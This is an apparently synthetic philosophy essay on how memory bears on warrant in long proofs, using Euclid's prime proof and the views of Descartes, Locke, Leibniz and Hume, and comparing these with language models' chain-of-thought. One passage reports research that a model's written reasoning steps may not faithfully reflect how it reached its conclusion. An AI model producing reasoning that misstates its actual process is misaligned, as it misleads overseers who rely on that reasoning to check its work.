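# Memory in long proofs and what it shows about chain-of-thought reasoning

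## Long proofs, memory and chains of thought

A mathematical proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either a starting assumption or a consequence of earlier statements. Philosophers call such a proof a demonstration, and a person who follows it sees at each step that the step follows from what came before. People can hold only a short demonstration in mind all at once. When a mathematician reaches the last line of a twenty-page proof, she accepts it even though most of the earlier lines are out of her mind and she could not recite them.

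What entitles a mathematician to rely on her memory of earlier lines in a long proof is an old problem in the theory of knowledge. Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993), to which much of the recent discussion responds, began from Descartes' image of a long deduction as a chain whose links nobody sees in a single look. A similar question now arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which also write long proofs, a fragment at a time. It is not obvious whether such a program relates to its earlier lines as a mathematician does to hers.

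### Euclid's proof and the lemma inside it

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to print in full, but it has the feature that makes long proofs puzzling. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. A lemma is a result that a mathematician proves first to use later.

Lemma: every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.

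1. Let *n* be a whole number greater than 1. If *n* is prime, it is its own prime divisor, and the lemma holds for it.
2. If *n* is not prime, some number *a* divides it, where *a* is greater than 1 and less than *n*.
3. If *a* is prime, the lemma holds for *n*. If not, some smaller number *b*, still greater than 1, divides *a*. Since *b* divides *a* and *a* divides *n*, *b* also divides *n*.
4. Going on in this way gives a decreasing sequence *n*, *a*, *b* and so on, in which every number divides *n*. A decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers must end, and this one can end only at a prime. That prime divides *n*.

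Theorem: no finite list contains all the primes.

5. Take any finite list of primes *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ, and let *N* be their product.
6. *N* + 1 is greater than 1, so by the lemma some prime *q* divides it.
7. If *q* were on the list, it would divide *N* as well as *N* + 1, and so it would divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1.
8. So *q* is a prime that is not on the list.

Euclid's own version differs a little. In Clark University's *Proposition 20*, an annotated English translation, he uses three primes to stand for any number of them and treats the case in which *N* + 1 is prime separately. As the commentary in Clark University's *Proposition 31* points out, he also never stated the principle behind line 4, that a decreasing sequence of numbers must end. He claimed only that there are more primes than "any assigned multitude". PrimePages' *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude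 of Primes (c. 300 BC)* explains that the Greeks thought of a line as something one can keep extending, rather than as an infinite thing of which we see a part.

The difficulty arises at line 6, where the prover uses the lemma without proving it again. This is called reinvocation, which means using a step again later in an argument after establishing it earlier. The term follows McGrath, who in *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism* describes an extended argument as one in which a person first accepts premises and later reinvokes them to establish conclusions.

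Line 6 needs the lemma because *N* + 1 is not always prime, though a student may suppose it is. Theorem of the Day, a website on famous theorems, gives the counterexample 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. Somebody who knew only that 30,031 is not prime would still need a reason to say that a prime divides it. In the number theory textbook on Gordon College's site, the author warns at this point that the claim requires proof, then derives it from another theorem in the book.

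A single line separates the lemma from its reuse in the version above, but in Euclid's *Elements* there are fifty-four propositions between them, by the numbering in Clark University's table of contents. The lemma for composite numbers (those above 1 that are not prime) is Proposition 31 of Book VII, and the theorem is Proposition 20 of Book IX. When Euclid uses the lemma, he writes only "Therefore it is measured by some prime number", where "measured" means divided.

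Suppose now that the gap is a thousand lines. The lemma is still true, and line 6 still follows from it. But in the short version, the prover can glance up from line 6 and see why a decreasing sequence has to end. After a thousand lines, she may remember the result but not the reasons for it, or she may remember the result slightly wrong. If she remembers the lemma as "every whole number has a prime divisor", she is mistaken, because 1 has none. She can still derive line 6, which is true because *N* + 1 is greater than 1, and line 8 is also true. She has reached a true conclusion from a false premise, and nothing at line 6 would alert her to the mistake.

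She could reread the lemma to correct this slip, but she would still depend on memory. While she rereads the opening pages, she forgets the later ones, and in a very long proof she never has all the lines in mind at once.

### Warrant, the a priori and defeaters

Warrant is whatever gives a thinker the right to hold a belief. A prover who has followed lines 1 to 4 has warrant for the lemma, but a pupil who believes it because he likes the sound of it does not, even though his belief is just as true. Some philosophers require that a thinker be able to produce her warrant on demand, while others, including Burge, do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he uses "warrant" as the general term for both support by reasons and support that the thinker need not understand or have access to. If warrant requires reasons that the prover can state, a prover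 who has lost lines 1 to 4 after a thousand-line gap has to recover them or find a substitute. If it does not, she may still have warrant for the lemma without them.

Warrant is a priori when its force does not come from sense experience. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, adopt a definition like this from Burge and note two of its features. First, a priori warrant can be fallible, since a person may reason without the senses and still reason badly. Second, experience may be necessary for getting the warrant without contributing to its force. For example, a student who uses a diagram to prove Pythagoras' theorem has to see the diagram, but the force of her warrant for believing the theorem does not come from seeing it.

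Christensen and Kornblith tell the two roles of experience apart by asking what would happen if the experience turned out to be a hallucination. Suppose the prover learns that the page on which she read lines 1 to 4 never existed. She still understands why the sequence has to end, so her warrant for the lemma survives. But if she believed the lemma only because a colleague told her it was true, she loses her warrant when she learns that she hallucinated the colleague.

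Memory is hard to place on either side of this distinction. When the prover uses the lemma again after a thousand lines, her memory of it might be like the diagram, a way of bringing the lemma back to mind, or like the colleague, a source she relies on for its truth. In the second case the argument seems to need a further premise, such as "I remember proving this, and my memory is usually right". That premise is about a particular person and her past, and only experience could support it. Euclid's proof states no such premise. Either the premise is implicit, and long proofs are partly empirical, or the prover may use what she remembers without it. Most of the philosophical dispute is about which is correct.

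A defeater is a consideration that removes the warrant for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence against the belief itself, as when somebody shows the prover what looks like a number with no prime divisor. Others give her reason to doubt that she proved or remembered the lemma correctly. She might learn that she had a high fever on the day she worked through it, or that she has lately been misremembering other results. The lemma may still be true in these cases, but she has no right to rely on it until she has checked it. McGrath speaks of "special reasons" to give up a belief, and excludes the general sceptical worry that one cannot rule out a faulty memory. This is sensible, because that worry applies to every remembered belief, and if it defeated warrant, nobody could finish a long proof.

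### The same proof from a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. When someone asks for Euclid's proof, the model runs its computation once on the request. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text, repeating this until the proof is complete. The text the model can draw on when it computes the next token is its context, which grows by one token with every pass. The eight lines above come to a few hundred tokens, so writing them takes a few hundred forward passes.

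In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write the procedure as a formula: Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ). Sₖ is the text after *k* cycles, M is the model's fixed computation, and ⊕ appends the new token. Since the right-hand side contains only the text and M, whatever the model worked out during one pass reaches the next only through the text. Models do store earlier results in a key-value cache, but on this account the cache saves computation and adds no information.

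Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she first walked in. Between resets she can read the board and add one word. If she writes out Euclid's proof this way, then at line 6 she does not remember proving the lemma. She finds it on the board, and may or may not recognise the handwriting as her own.

By line 6, the mathematician has lost sight of lines 1 to 4 and carries the lemma in her memory, while the model has those lines word for word in its context but keeps nothing else from the work of writing them. The model's record cannot fade, but the steps it has written may have no influence on its later computation, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions. Euclid's proof is also among the most often printed in mathematics, so a model could write line 6 because a similar line usually comes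 next in its training texts.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, contrasts it with reasoning that happens entirely in the model's hidden computation. The number of layers in the model limits how many steps it can take internally in one pass, but it can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which later passes can use as a kind of external memory. A model asked for a proof may try several approaches in its chain of thought and then give a tidy version as the answer. Levy and colleagues note that the model generates the chain of thought and the answer in the same way, token by token, so the problem of reinvocation arises for both.

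### Warrant and the reasoner

For any long proof, by a person or a machine, one can ask whether the conclusion is warranted and whether a single reasoner drew it.

Whether a single reasoner worked through the whole proof doesn't settle whether the conclusion is warranted. Suppose Ada proves the lemma and sends Ben only the statement, and Ben, who has good reason to trust her, writes lines 5 to 8. Ben may well have warrant for the theorem, although neither of them reasoned all the way from line 1 to line 8. Now suppose Ben works alone, convinces himself of the lemma by checking every number up to 100, and continues from there. He did all the work himself, but the conclusion lacks the warrant a demonstration ought to give it.

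The question about the reasoner and the question about warrant may still be connected. On Burge's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a reasoner can simply rely on an earlier step only if memory marks the step as her own. Otherwise she would have to acquire the warrant again each time she used the step, and reasoning over time would be impossible. If Burge is right, an answer about the reasoner has consequences for warrant. But this connection needs an argument, and anyone who treats the two questions as one has assumed it.

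Both questions are harder to ask when a model wrote the proof. Only a believer can have warrant, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. We can still ask whether line 8 gives a reader warrant for the theorem, and whether the model's line 6 depends on its lemma in the way the reader supposes. Candidates for the reasoner include each forward pass, the model, and the whole process of writing. A different model could take over at line 5, given the same preceding text, and nothing on the page would show the change.

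### The main positions

Descartes held that a long deduction can be certain but gets its certainty from memory. Locke held that people know a theorem even when they don't have its proof in mind, provided they remember having seen it proved, and Leibniz examined that answer in his reply. Hume argued that confidence should fall as reasoning lengthens, because reasoners are fallible at every step. In 1977 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm concluded that a lengthy deduction does not yield a priori knowledge, because it relies on memory; *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* discusses his view alongside Burge's. Burge replies that memory preserves the earlier steps together with their warrant, and adds no premise about the past. Christensen and Kornblith object that human memory reconstructs what it retains using background beliefs, many of them empirical, so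 the warrant of a remembered step is empirical too. McGrath rejects the idea that a remembered belief is only as good as its origin, and argues that a person who has forgotten a bad origin can be rational to keep the belief.

Levy and colleagues argue that a language model's written steps carry its computation forward without faithfully explaining it. If they are right, a chain of thought can read as a sound argument even though the model reached its conclusion in some other way.

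## Descartes: a long deduction borrows its certainty from memory

René Descartes first wrote about memory in long deductions in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished book he worked on mostly in the 1620s. He planned thirty-six rules and stopped at the twenty-first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020), he never explicitly refers to the book in his published writings or letters. In Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach's translation (Descartes, 1954), he says the mind can reach certain knowledge in only two ways, intuition and deduction.

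### Intuition, deduction and the chain

Descartes uses "intuition" to mean a grasp so easy and distinct that it leaves an attentive mind no room for doubt. His examples in Rule III include that he exists, that he thinks, and that a triangle has just three sides. Inference requires intuition too. To infer that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, a person has to see that 2 and 2 make 4, that 3 and 1 make 4, and that the equality follows from these two facts.

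Descartes adds deduction to intuition because people know many things that are not self-evident. They have derived them from known principles in a continuous movement of thought, seeing each step clearly as they took it. He compares this to knowing that the last link of a long chain connects with the first. We cannot take in all the links at a glance, but we can know this as long as we have followed them in order and remember that each one joins the next. Unlike intuition, deduction takes time and does not need everything to be evident at the moment. It works by "borrowing its certainty from memory", though Descartes softens this with "so to say".

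The expression could mean that memory is the source of the certainty, or that memory only stores a certainty the prover gained by seeing each link. On Burge's view, memory only stores it. Descartes does not choose between the two in Rule III, but he says there that a person who remembers everyone else's proofs but cannot solve a problem herself has learned history, not science. So whatever memory contributes, the prover must at some time have seen the connections herself.

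Whether a proof counts as intuition or deduction depends partly on its length. In Rule XI, Descartes says that an intuition must be clear and distinct, and must be grasped all at once rather than in steps. A deduction is a movement of the mind while someone is making it, but if it is simple, she can see it all at once after finishing it, and it then counts as intuition. Most readers can see line 7 of Euclid's proof this way, where a prime that divides both *N* and *N* + 1 would have to divide 1, but few can see all eight lines at once.

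### Running through the steps

In Rule VII, Descartes offers a remedy for the weakness of memory. Suppose he has learned, in separate acts of thought, how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. He does not yet see how A relates to E, and he cannot work it out unless he remembers all four relations. So he runs through them several times, intuiting each relation while moving on to the next. Eventually he passes from first to last so quickly that he leaves "hardly any parts to the care of memory" and seems to see the whole at once.

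Suppose A is twice B, B is three times C, C is half of D, and D is four times E. A person can see from these ratios that A is twelve times E only if she has all four in mind.

Descartes insists that thought move through the deduction continuously, because people who hurry toward a distant conclusion skip intermediate ones, and if they miss even one, the chain breaks and the result is no longer certain. Repeating the deduction therefore checks the proof as well as aiding memory, since the prover goes over every link again each time.

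His word for this kind of survey is enumeration, but he uses the word for several other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five senses:

- checking the steps of a deduction one has already made;
- setting out, before the deduction starts, the simpler problems that a hard problem contains;
- going through all the alternatives, as when Descartes proposes to show that the rational soul is not a body by sorting bodies into classes and showing that it belongs to none of them;
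- drawing one conclusion from several separate lines of argument;
- generalising from particular cases, as when one compares the circle with a few other figures of equal perimeter and concludes that it always has the largest area.

Most of these have little to do with memory, but checking a deduction involves it. So does combining separate lines of argument, because the prover has to remember her judgment on each point until she can put them together. Descartes says in Rule XI that the certainty of such an inference depends "in a way on memory".

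If the exercise succeeds, it is unclear what the proof is still for. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that on Descartes' view deduction has no real role in knowledge, and compared him with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who described proofs as "gas" for stimulating the imagination of pupils. Hacking found support in Descartes' doctrine that God creates the eternal truths by willing them and so has no need of proofs. Gaukroger, in *Cartesian Logic*, replies that Descartes developed this doctrine separately from his account of deduction and never discussed the two together. He dates Rule III to about 1619, while the doctrine of eternal truths first appears in letters of 1630. He also points out that the doctrine rules out any comparison between God's knowledge and ours.

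Gaukroger concedes that the exercise seems to aim at eliminating inferential steps, which makes the role of proof hard to explain. But in the example with numbers, the person who finally sees that A is twelve times E sees it through the four ratios. She still needs every step, and the exercise only shortens the time between them.

### A proof of a thousand steps

Most people can hold four relations in mind at once. Champagne (2016), in *God, Human Memory, and the Certainty of Geometry*, cites the psychologist George Miller's figure of seven items, plus or minus two, for what most people can take in without inference. At one step a second, a single run through a thousand steps takes nearly seventeen minutes, and by the end the prover has long since stopped thinking about the opening. Practice will make her faster, but it will not let her hold a thousand distinct inferences in mind at once.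 Likewise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a series goes on indefinitely, a person eventually loses track of some inferences however often she repeats it.

The exercise is still worth doing. In Rule XI, Descartes says its chief advantage is a better sense of how truths depend on one another. He illustrates this with numbers in continued proportion, where each is the same multiple of the one before, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. To find the two numbers between 1 and 8, a person has to consider three ratios together. Finding the three numbers between 1 and 16 involves four ratios but is easier, because she can first find the middle number, 4, and then 2 between 1 and 4, and 8 between 4 and 16. Someone who has run through many such series will notice at once that the problem can be divided this way.

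A mathematician can also divide a long proof. She might break a thousand steps into thirty or so lemmas, survey the proof of each lemma separately, and then survey the argument that connects them. This greatly reduces what she has to remember. But when she surveys the connecting argument, she has only the statements of the lemmas before her, and she relies on her memory of having proved each one.

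Writing helps in a similar way. Palmer (1997), in *Descartes' Rules and the Workings of the Mind*, describes Descartes' advice to form an "abbreviated representation" of a thing to make it easier to remember. Palmer also describes Descartes' view that memory is part of the body and retains figures as wax retains the impression of a seal. Descartes says he is writing down his rules so that he can consult them when old age has dimmed his memory, though Palmer suspects this is a stylistic flourish. A page preserves the statement of a lemma better than a brain does, but the prover must still think through the proof again to see why the lemma is true.

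In the *Rules*, the danger in a long deduction is that we forget steps or leave them out. Descartes is confident about the steps themselves. He claims in Rule III that deduction cannot go wrong when a human being performs it, and in Rule VII that if we have seen each link join the next, we may say we have seen how the first connects with the last. He does not yet ask whether a step that was perfectly clear when he took it might still have been false.

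### The triangle theorem after attention moves on

In *Meditation V* (1641), Descartes takes as his example the theorem that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. While he attends to the proof, he cannot help believing the theorem. Once he stops attending to the proof, he may come to doubt the theorem, even though he still remembers that he understood it clearly. He can doubt it because his nature may sometimes go wrong even in what seems most evident, and because he recalls having been sure of things he later judged false.

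In section 13 of Part 1 of *Principles of Philosophy* (Descartes, 2008), first published in 1644, Descartes writes that the mind is convinced of a theorem for as long as it attends to the premises. It cannot attend to them all the time, and doubt can return when it stops. Section 5 gives two grounds for such doubt. We have seen other people accept as self-evident what seems false to us, and for all we know, an all-powerful God made us so that we are always wrong.

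Descartes answers this doubt with a proof that God exists and does not deceive. From this he concludes that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true. He then no longer needs the proof about triangles in front of him, because it is enough to remember that he once perceived the theorem clearly. In the exchanges with his critics in the anthology *The Cartesian Circle*, he grants that an atheist can be clearly aware of the theorem, but denies that this is true knowledge, since somebody could always raise the doubt and the atheist would have no answer.

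Antoine Arnauld, a theologian among those critics, objected that the argument is circular. Descartes relies on clear perception to prove that God exists, and then relies on God to show that clear perceptions are true. Descartes answered by distinguishing what we perceive clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly. We are sure that God exists because we attend to the proof. Later, remembering that we perceived something clearly is enough to make us sure of it, provided we know that God is no deceiver.

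### Whether God guarantees memory

Willis Doney, in a 1955 article, read this answer as a claim about memory. On his reading, a clear perception needs no guarantee while it is present, but the memory of one does. God ensures that when a geometer recalls having clearly perceived a theorem, she really did perceive it clearly. This would save Descartes from the circle, because he could prove God's existence by present perception alone and then use God to secure what he remembers.

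In "Memory and the Cartesian Circle" (1962), Harry Frankfurt attacked the reading, arguing that Descartes was not worried about whether memory is accurate. Doubts about memory are easy to confuse with doubts about clear perception. Suppose a prover reaches line 6 of Euclid's proof and recalls the lemma. She may doubt her memory and wonder whether she proved the lemma or something slightly different. Or she may be sure that she proved exactly this lemma and found every step clear, but wonder whether things she finds so clear are true. A perfect memory would not remove this second doubt.

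The texts support Frankfurt's reading. In the Fifth Meditation, Descartes says he can come to doubt a theorem while still remembering that he perceived it clearly, so he takes the memory for granted. In the Third Meditation, he admits that God could easily make him go wrong even in what he thinks he sees "utterly clearly with my mind's eye", which is a doubt about present perception rather than memory.

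Descartes also declined a direct opportunity to say that God guarantees memory. In a 1648 interview, recorded in *Conversation with Burman* (Descartes, 2012), the Dutch student Frans Burman suggested that because memory is weak, it might still deceive someone who has proved that God is no deceiver. Descartes replied that he could say nothing about memory, and that everyone should test his own and use written notes if he doubts it. Burman's notes would be weak evidence alone, because Descartes didn't write them, but they agree with what he published.

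If Frankfurt is right, the circle is again a problem. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wagner's *Squaring the Circle in Descartes' Meditations* explains why. Someone who now doubts a proposition she once clearly perceived has to admit that it may have been false even then, though she could not help believing it. The same holds for each step in the proof of God's existence. Descartes can reply that nobody can doubt those steps while attending to them, but this may show only that doubt is temporarily impossible, not that the steps are true. Frankfurt's solution was that Descartes has a more modest aim, to show that we have no good reason to think reason unreliable. Others, including Nelson in *In Defence of Descartes* (1964), also tried to clear him of circular reasoning, and interpreters still disagree.

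Champagne accepts the memory reading but raises a different objection. If God makes human recollection trustworthy, he does so for atheists as well, and they can rely on their earlier proofs without knowing why they are entitled to. People use language well, he adds, without knowing where it came from. One could make the same objection if God guarantees clear perception instead. But Descartes denied that the atheist can answer the doubt, not that his theorem is true or his proof sound. A philosopher who, like Burge, does not require a thinker to be able to defend her belief can side with the atheist.

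### How much fits into one act of attention

Descartes' defence works only if a person can attend to the whole proof of God's existence at once. If she has to remember its early steps while she considers the later ones, she relies on past clear perceptions before she has any guarantee of them. Burman objected that the proof is quite long and uses several axioms, while the mind can think of only one thing at a time and each thought lasts an instant.

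Descartes rejected both assumptions. He said that the mind cannot think of many things at once but can think of more than one, as he was then aware of both talking and eating. Thoughts also take time, and a person can continue the same thought for a while. He concluded that we can grasp the whole proof, and that while we grasp it we are certain of not being deceived. Dubouclez (2013), in *Peut-on avoir plusieurs pensées en même temps* ("Can one have several thoughts at the same time"), traces Burman's assumption to Aristotelian schoolmen, many of whom held that the mind cannot conceive several axioms together. On Dubouclez's interpretation, Descartes thought that meditation can extend attention to more than one argument at a time. This resembles the exercise of Rule VII, which now has to succeed for only this one proof.

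Talking while eating is weak evidence that anyone can hold several axioms and the inferences between them in mind. The claim that thoughts take time also raises a problem. If a thought lasts ten seconds, its beginning is past by the time it ends, so the thinker must somehow have retained it. Descartes treats this as one continuing thought and not as a case of memory, but he does not say how long such a thought can last. A ten-second thought seems to differ only in degree from a seventeen-minute run through a thousand steps.

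When the prover returns to geometry, she stops thinking about the proof of God's existence, as she would with any other proof. Doney notes in a later paper, *Descartes's Conception of Perfect Knowledge*, that Descartes claimed to be as certain of God's existence as of anything else that seemed most certain to him. If she comes to doubt God's existence while working on triangles, the obvious way to answer the doubt is to go through the proof again, which she can do only if the proof is short.

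For Descartes, the best way to know a theorem is to have its whole proof in view. A prover who can run through a short proof almost at a glance comes close to this. At the end of a thousand-line proof, she has to rely on God's guarantee that what she once saw clearly is true, and on her own memory of having seen it. Descartes offers only practice and written notes to support that memory. Anyone who accepts his standard but rejects his proof of God must conclude that mathematicians have no certain knowledge of their longer theorems, or even of short ones while they are thinking about something else. Locke avoided this conclusion by changing the standard so that a remembered proof counts.

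## Locke and Leibniz: knowing a result whose proof is out of mind

John Locke's definition of knowledge seems at first as strict as Descartes' demand that a prover have the whole proof in view. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, he defines knowledge as the perception that two ideas agree or disagree. To know that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles is to perceive that this equality belongs to them. A geometer perceives this while she goes through the proof. An hour later, when she is thinking about something else, she no longer perceives it, so by this definition she no longer knows the theorem.

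Locke says people can think clearly about only one thing at a time. If they knew only what they were thinking about, even the most learned person would know just one truth, a conclusion Locke does not accept.

### Actual and habitual knowledge

Locke distinguishes actual from habitual knowledge. A person has actual knowledge while she perceives how her ideas are related. She has habitual knowledge of a proposition if she once clearly perceived how its ideas are related and remembers the proposition, so that she accepts it without hesitation whenever it comes up again.

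Locke distinguishes two degrees of habitual knowledge. In the first, a person sees the truth afresh each time she thinks of it. This is how she knows intuitive truths, such as that three is more than two, since she only has to recall the two numbers and compare them. In the second, she remembers having been convinced but does not have the proof in mind. If the proof is short, she can go through it again and regain actual knowledge. If she cannot recover it, she has only the result and the memory of her conviction. Philosophers now call such cases forgotten evidence. A language model is in a similar position when software replaces its derivation with a summary that gives only the result.

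### Why Locke changed his mind

Locke once thought that a geometer who remembers being certain of a result, but no longer has its proof in mind, has "something between opinion and knowledge". He considered this stronger than mere belief, which he thought relies on another person's testimony, because the geometer relies on what she saw for herself. But he didn't count it as knowledge, because she seemed to be trusting her memory and no longer perceived how the angles are related.

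On closer examination he decided that she does still perceive it, by another route. In the original proof she could not compare the three angles directly with two right angles, so she found other angles equal to both. Locke calls such go-betweens intermediate ideas. Once she has forgotten them, a different intermediate idea can take their place, namely that the relations between unchanging things do not change. Her new argument has four steps:

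1. I remember that I was once certain that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles.
2. To remember this is to revive something I knew, so the theorem was true then.
3. The ideas of a triangle and of two right angles do not change, and neither do the relations between them.
4. So the theorem is true now.

The same four steps apply to any theorem, however long its proof. Locke's example is Isaac Newton, who surely knows that a proposition is true when he reads it in his own book, although nobody could keep in mind the chain of ideas that led him to it.

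Locke gives a separate defence of step 3. A mathematician who proves something about one triangle applies the result to every triangle like it. Locke thinks she can do this only because the same ideas always stand in the same relations. Otherwise, she would have to repeat the proof for each new triangle, and there would be no general theorems.

### Whether she proved it in the first place

Few people would dispute step 3, but it does little to show that a remembered result is true, because unchanging relations also keep false statements false. Suppose a student once convinced himself that *N* + 1 in Euclid's proof is always prime. He remembers his certainty vividly, and the relations between numbers have not changed since, but his claim is still false.

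So the argument depends on the first two steps, which the unchanging relations do not support. The student may have accepted a bad proof, he may have proved a slightly different statement and misremembered it, or he may have proved nothing and be remembering a lecture. In any of these cases he could go through Locke's four steps with complete confidence.

The strongest reply on Locke's behalf starts from his remark that "remembrance is but the reviving of some past knowledge". If Locke is right, nobody can remember knowing something false. The student only seems to remember, while the geometer does remember, and the student's mistake is no reason to deny that she knows her theorem. Similarly, the fact that people mistake fallacies for proofs does not lead us to conclude that someone who follows a valid proof fails to know what it proves.

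Locke holds that a prover needs memory even while she is working through a proof, because by the last line of a long one she is relying on her memory of the early steps. He can therefore argue that if the mere possibility of a memory error deprived her of knowledge the next day, it would also have deprived her of knowledge when she reached the last line. So a critic who accepts that people can learn theorems from long proofs cannot deny that people know the theorems they remember proving just because memory is fallible.

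This seems to me a good defence of the claim that the geometer knows her theorem.

It does not support the "perfect certainty" that Locke also claims for her, since she cannot tell just by reflecting whether she remembers or, like the student, only seems to. Locke admits at the end of the same passage that memory is not always as clear as perception and decays with time in everyone.

The reply also leaves unclear whether the geometer needs the four steps. If remembering revives past knowledge, she knows the theorem again as soon as she remembers it, without an argument from unchanging relations. If she does need the argument, her knowledge rests partly on step 1, a premise about her own past. Locke's comparison of Newton with a witness who remembers seeing one man stab another suggests the second view, because a witness's knowledge comes from experience.

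### The face in the mirrors

Locke thinks that long proofs are less clear than intuition even when we remember every step. They take effort and attention, and they begin in doubt, whereas we can see that white is not black without first overcoming a doubt. He compares the knowledge a proof gives to a face reflected from one mirror to another. Each reflection gives knowledge of the face as long as it resembles the face, but it is a little dimmer than the one before. After many reflections, a person with weak eyes may not recognise the face at first sight.

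Locke insists that a prover must grasp each step intuitively, because otherwise that step would need a proof of its own. The steps stay clear however long the proof is, but keeping them together is difficult, because she must carry every one exactly in her mind and be sure that she has left none out. Memory often fails to do this in long deductions, which Locke gives as the reason people often take falsehoods for demonstrations.

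The mirrors illustrate this only in part, because the viewer can see that a reflection has gradually faded. A misremembered lemma, such as Euclid's without the restriction to numbers greater than 1, may seem just as clear as the correct one.

The comparison is also misleading because the geometer would not benefit from forgetting her proof, even though she could then replace a thousand steps with Locke's four. A mistake in any of the thousand steps may still make step 1, her memory of having known the result, false, and she could now also misremember the result.

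### Leibniz asks for the books

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he wrote in the early 1700s and never published. One speaker presents Locke's views, and the other gives Leibniz's replies.

Leibniz agrees that knowledge by demonstration depends on memory, even in the middle of a proof. Nobody can keep all the parts of a long demonstration in mind at once, and a person who kept going back to the earlier parts would never reach the end. But he objects that Locke, in arguing from unchanging relations, assumes that memory is reliable. Memory sometimes deceives us, and we sometimes think we took every precaution when we did not.

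Leibniz illustrates this with the auditing of accounts. An auditor wants to see the books, even if the treasurer remembers that last year's columns balanced. Leibniz likewise advises people to write out a long demonstration and go back over it as they would inspect a chain, one link at a time, using their hands to make sure they miss none. Descartes wanted to run along the chain until he could see almost all of it at once, but Leibniz thinks that a person who follows the right rule at every step can be assured of the whole without doing so. He says this gives as much certainty as human affairs allow, and that without writing it would be hard to establish the sciences at all.

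Leibniz also rejects Locke's claim about the single triangle. He says geometers reason from definitions, axioms and theorems they have already proved, all of which are general from the start. They do not derive their proofs from the figure they draw, which only helps them understand and focus. If he is right, general theorems do not depend on Locke's principle in the way Locke supposed, and most geometrical proofs use earlier results again.

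### Thinking with signs

About twenty years earlier, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (Leibniz, 2004), a short paper first published in 1684, Leibniz had argued that people often reason with signs without thinking about what the signs mean. His example is the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. Someone thinking about one does not usually consider what a side, equality, or a thousand is. She uses the words, remembers that she knows their meanings, and decides that she need not explain them to herself just then.

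Leibniz calls this blind or symbolic thinking, and says we use it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else. He contrasts it with intuitive knowledge, in which we have all the components of a notion in mind at once. Descartes and Locke instead use "intuitive" for the way we grasp a truth or a single inference.

Euclid's proof also involves blind thinking. Line 5 lets *N* be the product of the primes on the list, and *N* appears again in line 7. If the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, *N* is 30,030, but at line 7 the prover need not think of that number or the six primes. She works with the letter and remembers that she could say what it stands for. She therefore relies on memory within a single line, and would do so even if the proof were much shorter.

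Blind thinking can hide a contradiction. Leibniz's example is the phrase "the fastest motion", which everyone understands. If a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one of its spokes were extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than a nail on the rim, so the nail's motion would not be the fastest. The phrase "the largest prime number" is also made of familiar words, and it takes a proof like Euclid's to show that there is no such number.

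Leibniz lets people keep blind thinking, which they could hardly give up, but asks them to make sure that the things they define are possible and to use arguments whose conclusions follow from their form. Such an argument includes every necessary premise, and each premise is either an earlier result or an openly stated assumption. Any correct calculation is an example. To check that 59 × 509 is 30,031, a person multiplies 59 by 500 to get 29,500, multiplies 59 by 9 to get 531, and adds the two. She only has to follow the rules for digits correctly and can do so without picturing thirty thousand objects.

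### What the page carries

If the correctness of a step depends on the form of the characters, a reader who knows the rules can check it from a page that preserves those characters. Locke also saw some value in writing, noting that mathematicians can record numbers and figures in "visible and lasting marks", which fix the ideas more exactly than words usually do. But in his example, Newton reads a proposition in his own book and relies on remembering that he once saw why it was true. On Leibniz's view, Newton could turn to the proof and check it line by line, or ask someone else to do so.

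A person checking a written proof still needs memory. At line 900, she relies on having checked the 899 lines before it. She could tick each line as she checks it, but then she has to trust the ticks. Leibniz grants in the *New Essays* that people can have rigorous demonstrations on paper and still lack certainty in their minds, unless they remember having been perfectly rigorous.

Whether her use of the page makes her warrant empirical depends on what she takes from it. If she sees for herself why line 900 follows from the lines before it, then by Christensen and Kornblith's hallucination test the page merely helps her think. But if the ticks are her only reason for accepting the earlier lines, her warrant for those lines, and so for the conclusion, rests on experience.

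## Hume: confidence falls as reasoning lengthens

A person who ticks each line of a proof as she checks it may tick a line that is wrong. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that because people make such mistakes, their proofs never give them more than probability. He then argues that anyone who kept assessing her own reliability would end up believing nothing. Finally, he explains why people go on believing things anyway.

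### Certain rules and fallible reasoners

Hume grants that the rules of mathematics are certain, but says that people sometimes misapply them. He therefore treats reason as a cause whose natural effect is truth, though other causes can interfere. To decide how far to trust a conclusion, a reasoner must consider how often she has been right before and how complicated the question is. Her record can give her only a probability, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Peter Millican calls this the Uncertainty Argument in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*.

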